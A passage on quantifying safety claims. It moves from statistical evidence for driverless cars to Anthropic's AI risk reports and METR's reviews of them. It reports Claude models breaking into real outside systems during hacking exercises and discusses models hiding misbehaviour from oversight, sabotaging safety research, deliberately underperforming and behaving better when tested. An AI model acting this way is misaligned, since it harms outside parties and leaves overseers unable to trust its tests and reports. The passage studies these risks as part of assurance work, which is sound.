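The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied that formula to driverless cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had a fatality rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, or about one death in 92 million miles. To claim with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe, a company would need them to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

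Safe cars can easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the average driver has a 5% chance of passing, a car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference instead, so that evidence from before the road tests counts too. The assessor states a probability θ that the car already meets an engineering goal, which in their example is to be 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses it is only just worse than a human driver. After *n* miles without a fatality, confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is then

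θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Here ε is the goal, 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, and *p* is the human rate. The formula gives these results:

| Prior belief that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence | Confidence after 20 million fatality-free miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 12% |
| 50% | 273 million | 55% |
| 90% | 69 million | 92% |

An assessor who starts at even odds needs almost exactly as many miles as RAND calculated. Starting at 90% confidence reduces that to a quarter, but most of the assessor's final confidence then predates the driving.

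The last column roughly matches Waymo's position in August 2020, when, according to Zhao and colleagues, the company had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. Without a prior, 20 million fatality-free miles support a bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per mile at 95% confidence, about 14 times the human rate. After 100 million fatality-free miles, the bound would still be almost three times the human rate. Crashes are much more common than deaths, so a company can support a claim about crashes sooner, but a car that crashes less often doesn't necessarily kill fewer people.

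Nobody can prove that the machine-learning software that drives the car is correct. But many cars have a separate safety system with a simple job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, and engineers may be able to verify that system by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing a prior belief, such as 90%, on the share of similar systems that were in fact free of safety faults after their developers had verified them in the same way. There is little data of this kind, as with the probability of perfection.

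With a prior belief of 90%, a single fatality raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical figure rises only from 275 million to about 435 million. The increase is so large because the assessor has not said how far a good car exceeds its goal. The worst prior therefore gives good cars the best possible rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles because a tyre or an engine can always fail. A death is extremely unlikely at that rate, so it is strong evidence that this car is not a good one. To avoid such a large increase, the assessor would need a reason to believe in rates between the two extremes.

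These calculations also assume that the car and its driving conditions do not change, but companies update their software during testing and move into new cities. One defence of this assumption is that the safety system keeps the overall fatality rate roughly constant while the driving software changes. Zhao and colleagues call this only a first approximation, because new driving software will make different mistakes for the safety system to catch.

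Companies also record disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the car. Disengagements tend to become rarer as the software improves, but they could also become rarer while the danger grows, because a driver who has learned to trust the car may fail to take over when it matters. Zhao and colleagues think the trend is useful for planning tests but shouldn't be the basis for a decision about safety.

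### Risk claims with words for numbers

Fatalities per mile are easy to define, but general-purpose AI models are used for many tasks, and their developers usually describe the risks in words. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, publishes arguments made up of numbered claims, which a reader can examine much as they would an assurance case.

In 2025 Anthropic argued that two of its models posed no "significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The quotation comes from the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. This is a single assertion, but whether it is true depends on what "significant" and "significantly" mean.

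The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* used topics, such as "Prior expectations" and "Alignment assessment", as headings for its claims. The August 2026 edition improves on this by using full statements as headings. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue ends their developers didn't intend) is low.

Claim 5.4, one of the August claims, states that catastrophic harm from customers' use of the models is "unlikely compared with internal usage, and somewhat likely to be mitigated". The claim makes two assertions that need different evidence. Evidence about what customers let the models do could support the comparison with Anthropic's internal use, but the assertion about mitigation needs evidence about safeguards. An author should therefore split the claim.

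Claim 3 reads "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". "Pervasive" means that the model misbehaves across a wide range of situations, not just in particular ones. The claim makes one assertion, and its difficulty lies in "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experiments that deliberately trained models to misbehave suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
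- It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced it.
- Tests of the models' behaviour make it unlikely.

None of the four is as strong as "very unlikely", so the argument has to combine them to gain strength. This is the diversity rule, and it works only if the doubts are independent. Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. Independent doubts would multiply to less than 0.1%. If one undiscovered problem could explain all four pieces of evidence, the doubt might be as high as 10%.

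A model that could hide its misbehaviour might look good in tests, and so might its predecessors. Anthropic addresses this in Claim 1, "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning an ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. In an assurance case, this would be a sideclaim for any step that treats the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence. At the top of a list of eight claims, it looks like one reason among several, although much of the rest depends on it. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is also effectively a sideclaim, with the same function as the claim that a list of hazards is complete.

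"Low" in the conclusion is hard to make precise because a risk combines probability and severity. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and an even chance of two deaths have the same expected number of deaths. A more concrete version might be:

> The probability that a Claude model in use inside Anthropic between July and December 2026 takes an unauthorised action that causes at least 1,000 deaths is below 10⁻³.

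This invented claim specifies whose use, what period and what harm it covers. It leaves out some of what worried Anthropic, such as the possibility that a model might sabotage safety research in a way that does no damage until years later, when people rely on the results. The author would have to justify this omission, as with any concretion.

### Agreement with the conclusion but not the argument

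On 20 October, METR published its assessment of the August claim, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

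The reviewers also thought the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This objection is an undercutting defeater. It also changes how long the claim is likely to hold. Good safeguards might still work on next year's model, but a claim that depends on limited capability may not hold, because developers are working hard to make models more capable.

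Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose that such methods would give a result of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, used earlier for the test oracle, is then 0.3/1.5, or 0.2, so the result is weak evidence of low risk even if it is correct.

In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the subclaims weak. It agreed partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

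The February report also claimed that models automating research and development posed very little catastrophic risk. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this claim, for which the main evidence was a survey of 16 staff. METR had much more access to non-public data for the August edition. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both could be true, because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high. The disagreement about the threshold is easier to investigate than one about whether a risk is "low", because Anthropic set the threshold in advance.

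### Why a pfd doesn't transfer easily

A probability of failure on demand (pfd) would have suited Anthropic's claim poorly. A pfd weights each failure by how often the demand occurs in use, which makes sense when incidents at a plant arrive by chance. But an attacker looks for inputs on which the system fails and then sends only those. Suppose an attack program generates random variations of a request for help with a weapon, and the model wrongly complies with one in a million. Ordinary users may never send such a variation, but in a million attempts the program has a 63% chance of finding at least one. The attacker can then reuse it or share it.

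A claim about attackers therefore has to specify how much effort the system can withstand. "Ten skilled testers spent 500 hours and obtained no dangerous help" is a test result that a reviewer can check. The useful claim is that real attackers will also fail, which holds only if they have no more skill or time, and no better tools, than the testers. That condition could stop being true as soon as someone publishes a new technique.

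Even without attackers, a general-purpose model has no stable operational profile. A programmer and a nurse send it different requests, which is why Zhao's 2026 paper, the source of the earlier pfd formula, calls reliability a user-specific property. For example, a model might fail on 5% of one user's requests and never fail for 99 others. If all 100 users send the same number of requests, the model's average failure rate is 0.05%, which is of little use to the user whose rate is 5%.

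Evaluators can still measure a failure rate in one fixed setting. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 36%.

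That figure applies to one exercise with internet access switched on and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking switched off. Customers of Anthropic's general-release models don't work under those conditions. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests, so a repeat of the exercise might give different results.

Evidence about one version of a model may not hold for the next. The August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR's review appeared more than three months later. For a reactor, IEC 61508 accepts evidence from past use only if the system is identical, and training a new model is a much bigger change than repairing a program. Anthropic's appeal to experience with earlier models therefore needs a further claim, that the new model is no worse than the old ones. But a more capable model can be more dangerous even if it is no more inclined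 to cause harm, because it can do more with any access it gains.

Failure is harder to define for an AI model than for a protection system, which either opens the breakers in time or doesn't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real companies or other outside parties during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. An assessor could blame the models for not realising that the targets were real, the people who set up the exercise, or both, and the number of failures depends on that choice. Sabotage is even harder to count, because a test oracle may have nothing to detect if a model deliberately does mediocre work on a safety experiment.

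Finally, a model may suspect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use.

### Finding and weighing rare failures

Anthropic's search for the hacking incidents shows how much work it takes to count rare events. The company first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. Later, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

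Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those in a second scan, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That result depends on how well the reviewing model recognises such behaviour in transcripts of other Claude models.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR had cited weeks without a major incident as evidence in that model's favour. The January incident occurred in an evaluation, not in public use, so it doesn't contradict METR's observation. However, it went unnoticed for about seven months, and a record without incidents is weak evidence if nobody would have noticed a failure.

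Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a failure rate of about one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, some 2,500 times lower. Most of the difference comes from the choice of transcripts, many of which had no connection to hacking or the internet. An author could make the rate look lower by adding harmless transcripts to the total. For a claim about break-ins, the demands should be the runs in which a model had both a reason and an opportunity to break in.

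A failure rate also gives every failure equal weight. Apollo Research, a company that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, estimated the cost of the mistakes AI coding agents made in 25,400 of its own sessions. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke (2026) report that the costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the total cost and the costliest 10% for 57%. They warn that models can misbehave less often while doing more harm overall. For example, if the failure rate halves but the average failure becomes three times as costly, the total cost rises by half.

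To estimate losses too rare to appear in their data, the researchers fitted probability distributions to the costs and extended them. The best fits were a Pareto distribution, in which large losses become rarer only slowly as their size increases, and a Pareto distribution with a cutoff, beyond which losses quickly become very rare. An exponential distribution, in which large losses are rarer still, fitted much worse.

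The two best curves give very different predictions for 10,000 times as many sessions, or about 254 million. The costliest session would typically cost about $10,000 under the curve with the cutoff and about $760,000 under the other. The 25,400 sessions aren't enough to show which is right, because the curves differ mainly on events that haven't happened yet. An author who reports only one of these figures has made an assumption about the shape of the curve and should declare it. The method also extrapolates from ordinary coding mistakes, so it could miss a kind of failure that has never occurred.

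More testing alone won't solve this for the worst outcomes. Suppose a model will take part in 100 million sessions, and the developers want the total probability of a catastrophe to be at most one in a thousand. The probability of a catastrophe in each session must then be at most about 10⁻¹¹. To support that bound at 95% confidence by testing alone, they would need about 300 billion sessions without a catastrophe, which is 3,000 times as many as the model will take part in.

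### Numbers or words

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra complains that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that other people can cleanly check. She thinks this makes it premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" safety. Numbers would help with part of the problem. If Anthropic claimed that the probability of a catastrophe was below 1% and METR thought it was 3%, both would know that they disagreed. If Anthropic claimed only that the probability was "low", METR might agree while having a different probability in mind. With numbers, readers could also check whether a series of "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" steps supports the conclusion.

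The case against stating a probability is that nobody knows how to measure the main quantities. Cotra points out that there is no settled method for finding out whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may show only that the model learned in training to do well on them. A company that had to publish a probability could still produce one, but its precision would be misleading. It is easy to get an exact-looking result from invented inputs, as Barrett and colleagues did when they calculated a figure of 17% for taking a dangerous system offline.

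A claim without a number still needs to be precise. "Every action by a model with access to the training code goes through a monitor that can block it" is a much better claim than "the safeguards are strong", because an inspector can check it and one exception would refute it. It still needs a companion claim about how often the monitor recognises a harmful action. A number makes sense in that second claim, because engineers can plant known attacks and count how many the monitor catches, as long as they state which attacks they used.

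For the top claim, a probability can still be useful as the stated judgement of a named assessor who gives reasons. It shouldn't be presented like a pfd, because it isn't based on a series of representative tests. "Low" is also defensible for this claim if the author says what would make it false. Since METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, the obvious addition is a list, written before the next model is tested, of capability test results that would require withdrawing the claim.
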